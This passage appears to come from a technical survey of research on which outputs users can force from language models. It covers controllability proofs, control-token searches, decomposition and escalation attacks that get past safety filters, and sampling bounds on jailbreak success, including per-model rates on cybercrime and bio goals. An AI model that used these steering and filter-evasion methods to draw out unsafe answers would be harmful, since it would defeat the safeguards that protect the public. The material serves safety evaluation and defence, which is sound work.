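To test the idea, Glukhov and colleagues had a small language model break forbidden multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry into innocuous ones. The small model put these to a larger model behind a safety filter and combined the answers. With a Mistral model as the adversary, the average leak on the biology questions was 0.95, against 0.43 for a method that tried to jailbreak the larger model. The filter flagged the indirect questions 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak method. The advantage in chemistry was smaller, and for the Mistral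 model it wasn't statistically significant.

In such cases the transcript $c$ is not a sufficient state. The state has to be a pair $(c,k)$, where $k$ is what the user knows, and the unsafe set is a condition on $k$. Opening a new chat resets $c$ but not $k$. A backward reachable set computed from the replies alone would leave out the promotion example, because no reply in that conversation is unsafe.

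The example also shows why the user's knowledge matters when judging a single answer. The probability the user assigns to the right name rises from 1/8 to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1.

| After answer | Belief in the right name | Total leak | Added by this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.08 | 1.39 |

All three answers have the same form, but the last adds eight times as much as the first. Someone who tested each answer on a user with no prior knowledge would measure a leak of 0.17 every time and predict a total of 0.52.

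Glukhov and colleagues avoid this mistake by taking the worst case over a range of prior beliefs. They prove that if one answer leaks at most $\varepsilon$ to any user whose prior is in that range, then $k$ answers, where $k$ is now the number of questions, leak at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. This term is zero if the replies are deterministic. In the promotion example, the worst case for one halving question is a user who has already narrowed the candidates to two. That user gains $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the bound for three questions is $3\log 2$, or about 2.08, which is the correct total.

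Keeping the total leakage low makes the assistant less useful. One defence the paper analyses gives the real answer with a certain probability and otherwise returns nothing. If the provider wants ten such questions to leak no more than 0.69 in total, each may leak only a tenth of that, so the assistant can answer only one question in ten on average. Honest users who ask the same questions go unanswered just as often.

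The provider also has to assume how much the user already knows, since $k$ depends partly on books, websites and other assistants that the provider cannot observe. If it assumes the user is an expert who lacks one detail, almost any relevant answer might supply that detail, but if it assumes a beginner, it will approve answers that give a more knowledgeable user the last information they need.

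## Which outputs a prompt can force: controllability results

Recorded attacks can only add to the known part of the reachable set. In 2023, three groups of researchers tried to extend that part by proving that prompts exist for certain outputs, even if nobody has found those prompts. Control engineers call a system controllable if its operator can move it from any state to any other. If a chat model were controllable, a user could get an unsafe answer from every point in every conversation, and the model's invariance kernel would be empty.

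### Meanings as targets

An unsafe answer can take countless wordings, so Stefano Soatto and colleagues, in *Taming AI Bots*, set out to study which meanings a user can reach. A classifier trained on human judgements sorts complete sentences into classes, and a meaning is one such class:

$$[x]=\{x' : x'\sim x\},$$

where $x'\sim x$ says that the classifier puts both sentences in the same class. Two refusals without a word in common can have the same meaning. A classifier that only separates toxic text from everything else gives exactly two meanings, and the toxic one is then the unsafe set, with the classifier as judge.

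The paper calls a sentence meaningful if someone could have assembled it from pieces of text on the internet. A sentence is $\theta$-reachable if the model produces it with probability at least $\theta$. The model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model almost certain to produce it, with $\theta$ close to 1.

This definition requires a prompt to control the exact wording of an output, which is harder than controlling its meaning. To produce one particular 100-token sentence with 95% probability, a model must give each token a probability of about 99.95% on average. A prompt could make a harmful meaning almost certain even if no single wording came near 95%, because the probability of the meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings.

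### What a user gains by interjecting

In the paper's simplest version of the problem, the user chooses only the first token and the model writes the rest. In the second, the user writes the opening of a sentence, and in the third, the user and the model take turns. The paper does not prove how much taking turns enlarges the set of reachable outputs, but the extra moves cannot shrink it.

Interjecting helps because the user can react to what the model happens to produce. Suppose a user wants a letter in four parts, and each part comes out as intended with probability 0.7. A single opening prompt then produces the whole letter with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%. Suppose instead that the user reads each part and sends a correction that raises the next part's probability to 0.9. The first part also has probability 0.9, because the user can concentrate on it alone. The probability of getting the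 whole letter is then $0.9^4$, or 66%. With a threshold of 50%, only the user who interjects can reach the letter.

Steering of this kind works best if the user can tell what state the model is in. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) prove that in standard language models the visible tokens determine the history of internal states. They also give examples of modified models in which several histories fit the same visible text, so the user can't tell which one occurred.

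*Taming AI Bots* proves two theorems about the turn-taking version. In both, the model and the user each write one token per turn, and the user tries to control the last $\ell$ tokens of the context. The user writes about half of those tokens.

- Control is possible *only if*, whatever the most recent tokens are, some choice of earlier tokens can produce any desired next token.
- Control is possible *if* changing the token in one particular position, with the rest of the context fixed, runs through every possible next token exactly once.

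The second condition is extremely demanding because it would require that, after "The capital of France is", swapping a single earlier word could make the model continue with any token in its vocabulary. The paper doesn't show that any real model meets this condition. Instead, it assumes that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings in an effectively reversible way. It calls this assumption the "most fragile element" of the analysis and considers it infeasible to test at the necessary scale. Its experiments test whether models can classify meanings, not whether users can steer the models.

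Later researchers have also objected to the assumptions. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes them as strong and notes that a meaning that is reachable in theory may have a negligible probability in practice. *GenCtrl* (2026) calls the assumptions behind such theories "impractical" and estimates reachable sets by sampling instead.

Even a proof of controllability would apply only to a model whose way of replying is fixed. *Taming AI Bots* also considers a bot that uses its own control input to delay reaching a toxic state for as long as possible, while changing harmless replies as little as possible. This bot has the same role as the defender in the discriminating kernel, with the added requirement that it remain useful. According to the paper, this problem probably has no tractable solution for today's models without simplifying assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

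### A limit on one attention layer

*What's the Magic Word?*, by Aman Bhargava and colleagues, drops the restriction to meaningful sentences and works with tokens. The user adds at most $k$ control tokens in front of a fixed text $x_0$. The reachable output set $R_y^k(x_0)$ contains every output that the user can make the model produce next in this way, assuming the model always picks the most likely token. Outputs that the user types into the transcript don't count.

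The paper proves that certain outputs lie outside the reachable set of a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. For each token, the layer computes a weighted average of vectors that come from all the tokens, called values. Consider one token of the fixed text. Let $y_0$ be the layer's output for it without any control tokens, and let $G$ be the total weight on the fixed text before the weights are scaled to add up to one. Control token $j$ contributes a value $v_j$ with weight $w_j$, so the output becomes

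$$y=\frac{G\,y_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j v_j}{G+\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Now choose a target $y^*$ and split every vector into a part along $y^*$ and a part at right angles to it, marked $\perp$. If the output equals the target, nothing can remain at right angles. The denominator doesn't affect this, so the control tokens have to satisfy

$$G\,y_0^{\perp}+\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j v_j^{\perp}=0.$$

Control tokens have limited influence. If no value is longer than $C$ and no weight is larger than $W$, then $k$ tokens can cancel a sideways part of length at most $kWC$. The target is therefore unreachable whenever

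$$\lVert y_0^{\perp}\rVert>\frac{kWC}{G}.$$

Both limits follow from the model's parameters and the lengths of the token vectors. $C$ is the longest control vector, $M_u$, times the largest factor $\sigma_v$ by which the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector. For the weights,

$$W=\exp\!\left(\frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u\,M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}\right),$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_{\text{key}}$ are the corresponding factors for the two matrices that determine the weights, $M_x$ is the length of the longest fixed vector and $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of dimensions in which the layer compares tokens.

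For example, let $G=20$, $W=4$, $C=1$ and $\lVert y_0^{\perp}\rVert=0.9$. The user has to cancel $20\times0.9=18$, and each control token can supply at most 4, so the user needs at least five tokens, and even five may not be enough. If the fixed text had twice the weight ($G=40$), the user would need at least nine. A larger $G$ therefore makes outputs harder to reach, although the paper's discussion suggests the opposite.

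The bound can prove that an output is unreachable but never that it is reachable. The bound can also be very loose because $W$ is an exponential. If the exponent is 10, each control token may have a weight of up to about 22,000, so the bound excludes almost nothing unless $G$ is also very large. It also covers only one layer, whereas a language model has dozens, with other operations in between. The paper leaves extending the bound to several layers as an open problem.

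### How many tokens it takes to change the next one

For whole models, the researchers used a computer search. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles, chose a target token for each, and looked for at most ten control tokens that would make the target the model's most likely next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, all from 2023.

| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
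|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking, likely or not | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The share of targets the search failed to reach fell roughly exponentially as the permitted number of control tokens grew. In the third experiment, four or fewer control tokens made some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely. Among the targets the search reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to the number of control tokens needed to reach it.

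A low initial likelihood does not exclude an output because it describes the model's behaviour with one particular context. Reachability depends on the best context the user can find:

$$P(y\mid x_0)\ \text{small}\quad\text{does not imply}\quad \max_{|u|\le k}P(y\mid u,x_0)\ \text{small}.$$

After "The capital of France is", the word "Tuesday" is extremely unlikely, but it becomes likely if an earlier sentence says that every answer in this game is a day of the week and today's answer is Tuesday. Falcon has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which gives about $10^{48}$ possible sequences of ten control tokens. An output can be very unlikely after nearly all of these sequences and almost certain after a few. A developer who measures how often a model gives unsafe answers to ordinary prompts therefore learns little about whether some other prompt would produce one.

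The 46.4% figure is a lower bound, since the search may have missed prompts that work. But some tokens may be unreachable with any prompt. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) mentions that language models can be unable to predict some tokens. This can happen because a model scores each token by comparing its vector with one computed from the context. If a token's vector lies halfway between those of two others, its score is always the average of theirs, so it can never be the single most likely token, even though softmax always gives it some probability.

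The same experiment is strong evidence against the second condition in *Taming AI Bots*. If that condition held, one well-chosen token before the fixed text would be enough to produce any target. For one-token prompts, the search tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that made the target most probable. For more than half of the targets in the third experiment, the search found no prompt that worked, even with up to ten control tokens.

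### Making a rare behaviour likely

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) study behaviours, such as politeness or toxicity, rather than particular texts. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). They prove that, under three assumptions, some prompt lowers a model's expected score to that of its worst part, however well the model behaves without a prompt.

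1. The model's probability distribution over whole texts is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part, $P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$, with $\alpha>0$.
2. The parts remain distinguishable. In text typical of $P_-$, each further sentence favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
3. The bad part has an expected score of at most $\gamma<0$ after any prompt whatsoever.

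The proof works like a detective's reasoning. A prompt $s$ is evidence about which part of the mixture is writing, and Bayes' rule updates the odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{bad}\mid s)}{\Pr(\text{good}\mid s)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Some text of $n$ sentences makes the last ratio larger than $e^{\beta n}$. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, while a small $\alpha$ only sets the starting point. To bring the expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, a prompt of

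$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\right)$$

sentences is enough. With $\alpha=e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this comes to 4.7, so five sentences suffice. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer would add less than one and a half sentences. If the developer generates 100 replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the guarantee needs about one more sentence.

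The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem also assumes that the model has a part, with a fixed weight $\alpha$, that behaves badly throughout and that the context can bring out. A model that ignores the conversation and gives an unsafe reply at random 0.1% of the time does not meet this assumption. The chance that $n$ replies are all unsafe is $0.001^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so no part with a fixed weight behaves badly throughout. No prompt makes this model's unsafe replies more likely, although a user could still get one by asking often enough.

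Only experiments can show whether real models contain such a character. Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from 2023. They had no way to extract the bad part of a model, so they trained a separate version of Llama to stand in for it. For disagreeable statements, they estimated that it would take about three sentences to bring the odds to even, and the model's behaviour did deteriorate within a few sentences. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the deterioration by about one sentence.

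They also found that $\beta$ was about five times smaller in the version of the model without safety training. From this, they conjecture that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with the right text.

These tests scored the next sentence for simple attitudes, such as disagreeableness or opposition to immigration. To give a detailed harmful answer, a model must sustain the behaviour for much longer and know the content. The third assumption also fails for a whole system if a classifier outside the model reliably replaces bad replies with refusals, because the system then has no part that behaves badly after every prompt.

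### When the model's replies push back

Wolf and colleagues extend the argument to conversations. At first the replies nearly always come from the well-behaved part, and each reply adds evidence for that part to the transcript. A user who bluntly asks for an offensive remark gets a refusal, which makes the next attempt harder. Under further assumptions about how similar the two parts are, the user can still succeed, but the total text the theorem requires grows with the length of the model's replies.

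Ignoring smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds serves as a one-number state. Let $|q_t|$ and $|a_t|$ be the number of sentences in the user's message and the model's reply at turn $t$, and let $\beta'$ be the most that one of the model's sentences restores on average. While the model is still behaving well,

$$L_{t+1}=L_t+\beta|q_t|-\beta'|a_t|.$$

The measured ratio $\beta'/\beta$ was between 1.5 and 3, so the user has to write one and a half to three sentences for every sentence in the replies just to stay level. Take $\beta=5$, $\beta'=7.5$ and a starting value of −20. Four sentences in one message bring the odds to even. If the user instead writes two sentences per turn and the model answers with one, these are the values after each of the user's messages:

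| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence replies | −10 | −7.5 | −5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Two-sentence replies | −10 | −15 | −20 | −25 | −30 |

The user reaches the target in five turns and ten sentences when the model's replies are one sentence long, but moves further from it every turn when they are two sentences long. Once the odds favor the model's bad part, most replies come from that part and begin to help the user.

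This fits the finding that a refusal left in the transcript makes later compliance less likely. It also explains why removing refused exchanges, as Crescendo does, helps an attacker so much, since the term $\beta'|a_t|$ disappears for those turns. However, the theorem doesn't explain why escalation attacks gain from the model's replies. Under the theorem, an attacker always needs more text in a conversation than in a single message, whereas in some experiments the conversation history made the model more compliant. The mild answers in an escalation attack apparently don't count as evidence of good behaviour as refusals do.

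### Any output, if the user could choose the vectors

The main extension since 2023 concerns the architecture of language models. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. This holds however the transformer was trained, provided that the user can choose the input vectors freely.

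The core of the proof is short. A typical transformer layer rescales its input $x$ to a limited length, computes a correction $f$ from the result and adds this to the original input, giving $x+f(\text{LN}(x))$, where LN is the rescaling. To produce a target $y$, the user needs an input with

$$x=y-f(\text{LN}(x)).$$

The correction has bounded length, so the right-hand side stays within a fixed distance of $y$ and maps a large enough ball into itself. Since the map is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives it at least one fixed point in that ball, and that point is the input the user needs. If every layer can produce every target, then a stack of these layers can too.

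This is compatible with the attention bound in *What's the Magic Word?*, which applies when the control vectors have limited length and part of the input is fixed. Here the user controls every vector and can make it any length. Jiang and Haghtalab also show that attention without the added input is not almost always surjective.

A chat user can't choose arbitrary vectors, because each typed token gives the model one of a finite list of vectors. The model's own output also becomes part of the input for later tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems therefore don't apply directly to attacks through prompts. By choosing vectors freely, they made GPT-2, a model from 2019, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The sentence could not have been in its training data, so the output was not evidence of what the model had learned.

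### From one token to a harmful answer

Forcing a single token does not imply forcing a harmful answer. Suppose that for each token of an answer, some prompt makes that token the most likely one at its place. The prompts may all be different, while the user needs one that works for the whole answer:

$$\forall i\ \exists u:\ u\text{ forces token } i\qquad\text{is weaker than}\qquad \exists u\ \forall i:\ u\text{ forces token } i.$$

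A model that always picks the most likely token gives one reply to each prompt. With Falcon's vocabulary, there are about $10^{48}$ possible ten-token additions to a fixed text, so they can produce at most about $10^{48}$ different replies. There are about $10^{482}$ sequences of 100 tokens, so ten control tokens can reach only a tiny fraction of them, even if they could force any single next token.

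Short prompts may still produce harmful answers, because an attacker rarely needs one exact sequence. Any wording with the right content will do, so a few reachable replies may be enough. Control over tokens can also help an attacker get harmful content indirectly. Jiang and Haghtalab point to attacks that make the model begin with an agreeable phrase, which makes a harmful continuation more likely. The phrase itself is harmless, and the model may still refuse after producing it.

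The experiments in *What's the Magic Word?* tested only the next token, so they can't show how often such an opening leads to a harmful answer. The paper leaves longer outputs, chat and written-out reasoning to future work. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so a token forced at the start of the reasoning may have little influence on the final reply. Many also have classifiers that can block a reply regardless of its first token.

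Forcing a model to output a complete harmful text can also be harmless if the user already has the text. For example, when a user pastes in a paragraph and asks the model to repeat it, the output is reachable but gives the user nothing new. Jiang and Haghtalab note that an attack that requires knowing the target text in advance cannot extract new information. In robotics, forcing a known output is dangerous, because someone may know exactly which path would make a drone hit a person and need only get the drone to fly it.

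## Estimating reachable sets from sampled conversations

The controllability theorems depend on assumptions about a model's inner workings that nobody has verified for a deployed assistant. Sampling avoids those assumptions. An analyst runs many conversations, records the outputs and calculates what the sample could have missed. *GenCtrl*, released in January 2026 by researchers at Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford, uses sampling to estimate which outputs a user can reach. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduced C3LLM, which instead bounds the probability of a catastrophic reply.

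### From conversations to a reachable set

*GenCtrl* defines a reachable set $\mathcal R_t(x_0)$ for a starting prompt $x_0$. This set resembles the forward reachable set, but it contains measured outputs instead of states, and only those at exactly turn $t$. To catch an unsafe reply at any turn, an analyst would have to repeat the analysis for each turn or measure the whole transcript.

Outputs such as a formality score can take any value between 0 and 1, but a model can write only finitely many texts of a given length, so it can reach only finitely many scores. The method therefore groups scores into $N$ bins (in this section, $N$ is the number of bins, not turns). With a tolerance of 0.1, the formality scale has ten bins. A safe/unsafe measurement already has two bins, and the researchers recommend such a split when finer bins would need too many samples.

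To estimate the reachable set, the analyst chooses a probability distribution over user inputs, runs $m$ independent conversations up to turn $t$, and scores the replies. The estimated set contains every category that came up or, for continuous scores, every score within the tolerance of an observed one.

How large must $m$ be? No sample can catch arbitrarily rare outputs, so the analyst sets a threshold $p$ and looks only for bins with at least that probability. One conversation misses such a bin with probability at most $1-p$, and $m$ conversations all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$, and requiring at least as many conversations as bins, gives

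$$m\ \ge\ \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

For a safe/unsafe split and 95% confidence, $N=2$ and $\delta=0.05$. If $p=0.01$, then $\log 0.025/\log 0.99 \approx 367.04$, so the analyst needs 368 conversations.

| Threshold $p$ | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 72 |
| 1% | 368 |
| 0.1% | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 36,887 |
| One in a million | About 3.7 million |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the model, the number of turns or the length of the messages. The method doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so it works on any chat service. An analyst who only wants to avoid missing the unsafe bin can set $N=1$, which lowers the number of sampled conversations required from 368 to 299.

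The researchers tested the bound using one-turn conversations with Gemma3-4B. They approximated the true distribution of formality with 10,000 replies and then ran the algorithm 200 times. The formula required 104 samples, and at that size the estimates met the 95% confidence guarantee. About 40 samples would have been enough, so the bound was about 2.5 times as large as necessary in this case.

One of the paper's own examples errs in the other direction and uses too few samples. It tests whether prompts can keep a model's toxicity score in a certain range, with eight bins, $p=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$. The paper gives a sample size of 2,204, but the calculation mixes a base-10 logarithm with a natural one. The formula gives 5,073, and with only 2,204 samples the guaranteed confidence would be about 12% instead of 95%.

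### Outputs reachable from every starting prompt

A reachable set belongs to one starting prompt. To find out what a user can achieve regardless of how the conversation began, *GenCtrl* samples $k$ starting prompts, estimates a reachable set for each and keeps the outputs they all share:

$$\hat{\mathcal C}_t=\bigcap_{i=1}^{k}\hat{\mathcal R}_t\bigl(x_0^{(i)}\bigr).$$

This is an estimate of the controllable set. Since no sample can cover every possible start, the researchers aim for outputs reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting prompts. Their theorem requires

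$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and $\delta_C$ is the permitted chance of failure at this step. The experiments use $\alpha=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and an overall confidence of 95%. With ten bins and $p=0.05$, that works out at about 60 starting prompts with 200 conversations each, or some 12,000 conversations.

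The estimate can leave out outputs that meet the 90% standard, although the paper states that it doesn't. Taking the intersection removes any output that even one sampled starting prompt fails to reach. An output reachable from 95% of starting prompts would remain after 60 intersections less than 5% of the time. A gap in the estimated controllable set may therefore mean only that one or two of the sampled prompts failed.

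A safety analysis should take the union of the reachable sets, or report the share of starting prompts from which an unsafe answer appeared, because an attacker can often choose how a conversation begins. The controllable set is unsuitable because it is the intersection of the reachable sets, so it leaves out an unsafe answer that a user can get from only one of 60 starting prompts.

### The formality experiment

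The main language experiment tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, three small open models. Another model wrote the conversation openings. A simulated user then asked for a text with a randomly chosen level of formality, and a classifier scored the reply. If the score did not match the request, the model received an automatic message stating whether its text was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and actual scores. This continued for up to five turns. In one version the first message contained only the request, and in the other it also included five example texts at different levels of formality.

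Without examples, no model was fully controllable by the fifth turn, although the range that users could reach from every starting point grew as the conversation went on. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by turn five, but SmolLM3-3B did not. A single turn with examples helped the first two models more than five turns of feedback without examples, while the feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more.

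A model that can cover the full range of scores can still miss the one the user requested. In one conversation the user wanted a formality of 96.31%, and Qwen3-4B wrote five replies that all scored above 99.6%, with the fifth identical to the second. Larger Qwen models had wider controllable sets, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

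Success on one task is also a poor predictor of success on another. With five examples, Qwen3-4B covered the whole formality scale but only 7% of the range when users asked for a particular average word length, while Gemma3-4B covered 61% of that range. But Gemma3-4B wasn't fully controllable even when the only choice was between an odd and an even number. None of the experiments measured unsafe replies, so they test the method but don't show which harmful outputs a user can reach.

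### What it means when an output is missing

*GenCtrl* concludes from the theorem that a target outside the estimated set is unreachable with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof shows only that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the sample contains every bin with probability at least $p$ under the chosen input distribution. An output missing from the sample may be reachable but rare under that distribution.

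The formality results are a counterexample to the stronger claim. Without examples, some levels of formality were missing for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. When the first message included five examples, which any user could have typed, the same models reached those levels because the distribution of inputs had changed.

The difference can be extreme for an escalation attack. In a longer version of the toy conversation, a user might have to press on ten times in a row to get the unsafe answer. A user who always presses on gets it every time, but a simulated user who picks one of the three moves at random each turn gets it with probability $3^{-10}$, or about one in 59,000. More than 99% of samples of 368 of these random conversations would contain no unsafe answer.

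In general, let $q(u)$ be the probability that the simulated user sends the sequence of messages $u$. Sampling measures the left side of

$$\sum_u q(u)\,\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid u)\ \le\ \max_u\ \Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid u),$$

and an adversary looks for the right side. The average alone cannot reveal how far apart they are, because an average of 1% could come from a few sequences that always work or from many that rarely do.

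The average success rate across simulated conversations limits an attacker's success rate only if the attacker resembles the simulated user. If the attacker is at most $c$ times as likely as the simulated user to send any given sequence, the attacker's success rate is at most $c$ times the average. With an average of 1% and $c=10$, the limit is a useful 10%. But if the attacker always sends one sequence that the simulated user would send once in a billion conversations, $c$ is a billion and the limit is far above 100%.

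The researchers list this restriction among their limitations. Their guarantees hold only for the chosen input distribution, measurement and starting prompts. They also suggest estimating reachable sets under adversarial inputs as a future use. That would be a better test, but it would still cover only the adversary whose messages the analyst sampled.

### Bounding the probability of a catastrophic reply

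C3LLM starts from the observation that, among enough conversations, some will produce a catastrophic reply from any model. Wang and colleagues therefore ask how probable one is. Given a distribution $D$ over conversations and a judge $J$ that returns 1 if a reply achieves a particular harmful goal, they estimate

$$\Pr_{D}\bigl[\,\exists\,i:\ J(r_i)=1\,\bigr],$$

where $r_i$ is the reply at turn $i$. A catastrophic reply counts wherever it occurs, so this is the probability version of a tube.

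The main evaluation uses 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 chemical or biological and 40 concerning cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote questions that were related to it but less harmful, and 100 of these became the nodes of a graph. An edge joins two questions if their meanings are similar without being nearly identical. A conversation consists of five different questions from the graph, with all the model's earlier replies in the transcript. There are about nine billion possible sequences for each goal. The researchers define four distributions over them:

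| Distribution | How it picks the questions |
|---|---|
| Random | Any unused question, with a jailbreak text in front 20% of the time |
| Path | Each question is a neighbour of the one before |
| Path to target | As above, but the last question is close to the harmful goal |
| Adaptive | Moves to a neighbour, usually closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal |

The process that generates a conversation has its own state, which consists of the current question and the set of questions already used. In the adaptive version, the state also includes whether the model has just refused. This version is therefore a closed-loop attacker, though it chooses from a fixed list of questions by a simple rule.

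For each goal and distribution, the researchers ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the replies and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. This standard method finds all the probabilities that are compatible with the observed count. Its upper end is the probability at which so few catastrophic conversations would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the probability at which so many would occur only 2.5% of the time. If none of the 50 conversations is catastrophic, the upper end solves

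$$(1-p)^{50}=0.025,$$

which gives $p=7.1\%$. If 16 of the 50 are catastrophic, the interval runs from 19.5% to 46.7%.

These are the median intervals across the 40 cybercrime goals:

| Model | Random | Path | Path to target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
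| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

On the chemical and biological goals, Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 0.1–10.6% under all four distributions. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 reached 55.4–82.1% under the random distribution. The researchers attribute Nova Premier's low figures largely to built-in guardrails that often blocked unsafe content. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

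The results in the table also depend heavily on the simulated user. For Claude Sonnet 4, the interval for the adaptive distribution lies almost entirely above the one for the random distribution, although both draw on the same questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the order is reversed because the jailbreak texts worked well on it. So a low bound under one distribution doesn't carry over to another, even when both are simple ways of choosing from the same list.

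The intervals have other limitations. A median across goals hides the worst ones, and an attacker might care about only one goal. About 80 of the 1,632 intervals (68 goals, four distributions and six models) could miss the true value even if everything works as intended. The intervals also describe GPT-4o's verdicts, so more samples would not correct the judge's errors. Finally, the researchers interpret an interval of 40–60% to mean that at least 40% of the possible sequences are dangerous, which is true only if all sequences are equally likely.

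Wang and colleagues compare their bounds with simpler tests. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound exceeded the single-question failure rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 cybercrime cases. Much of this gap could come from having five chances instead of one, since the lower bound exceeded the failure rate for fixed five-question scripts by the same margin in only 22 cases. But the researchers also give examples of questions that models refused when asked alone and answered in the middle of a conversation, so the earlier turns mattered in some cases.

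### What each method certifies

When a sample contains no unsafe conversation, the two methods give the same answer. *GenCtrl* with two bins and $\delta=0.05$ requires $2(1-p)^m\le0.05$, where the factor of two comes from the number of bins. C3LLM's upper bound solves $(1-p)^m=0.025$, because the 0.05 is split between the two ends of its interval. With either method, 50 safe conversations therefore rule out probabilities above 7.1%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 368.

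They differ once unsafe conversations appear.

| | *GenCtrl*, safe/unsafe | C3LLM |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Whether unsafe outputs occur with probability at least $p$ | How probable a catastrophic reply is |
| Which replies count | The one at turn $t$ | Any in the conversation |
| No failures in 50 conversations | Probability below 7.1% | Probability below 7.1% |
| Ten failures in 50 conversations | An unsafe output is reachable | Probability between 10% and 34% |

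*GenCtrl* is more informative when there are many kinds of output and the analyst wants to know which can occur at all. For a single unsafe category, C3LLM's interval is more informative. Its lower bound also holds for the best attacker, who succeeds at least as often as any other. In both methods, the upper bound holds only for the simulated user that was tested, and a better attacker could exceed it.

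Sampling more conversations lowers the upper bound, but the bound still applies only to the specified way of choosing questions. *Lumos* (2025) presents a language for writing such specifications and includes one that samples 1,000 three-turn dialogues. If all 1,000 were safe, the upper bound would be 0.37%.

### Looking for rare failures

Could a cleverer way of sampling get closer to what an adversary can do? One difficulty is that plain sampling is wasteful when failures are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the waste. They alter a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sample replies $x_i$ from the altered model and correct for the change:

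$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of the reply under the original and the altered model, and $h$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that the altered model produces a thousand times as often as the original counts for a thousandth as much. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights.

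This measures the model's randomness for one fixed message, whereas an adversary also chooses the message. Angell and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having another model reword each harmful query 25 times, without attempting a jailbreak. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

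Their forecasts partly account for the worst case. If a share $s$ of messages has a harm probability above some level, then the chance that at least one of $n$ new messages exceeds that level is $1-(1-s)^n$. Estimates from 30% of the reworded queries reliably predicted this chance for the other 70%. The formula assumes an attacker who draws $n$ messages at random from the same distribution. This is a stricter test than an average, but a weaker one than a deliberate search.

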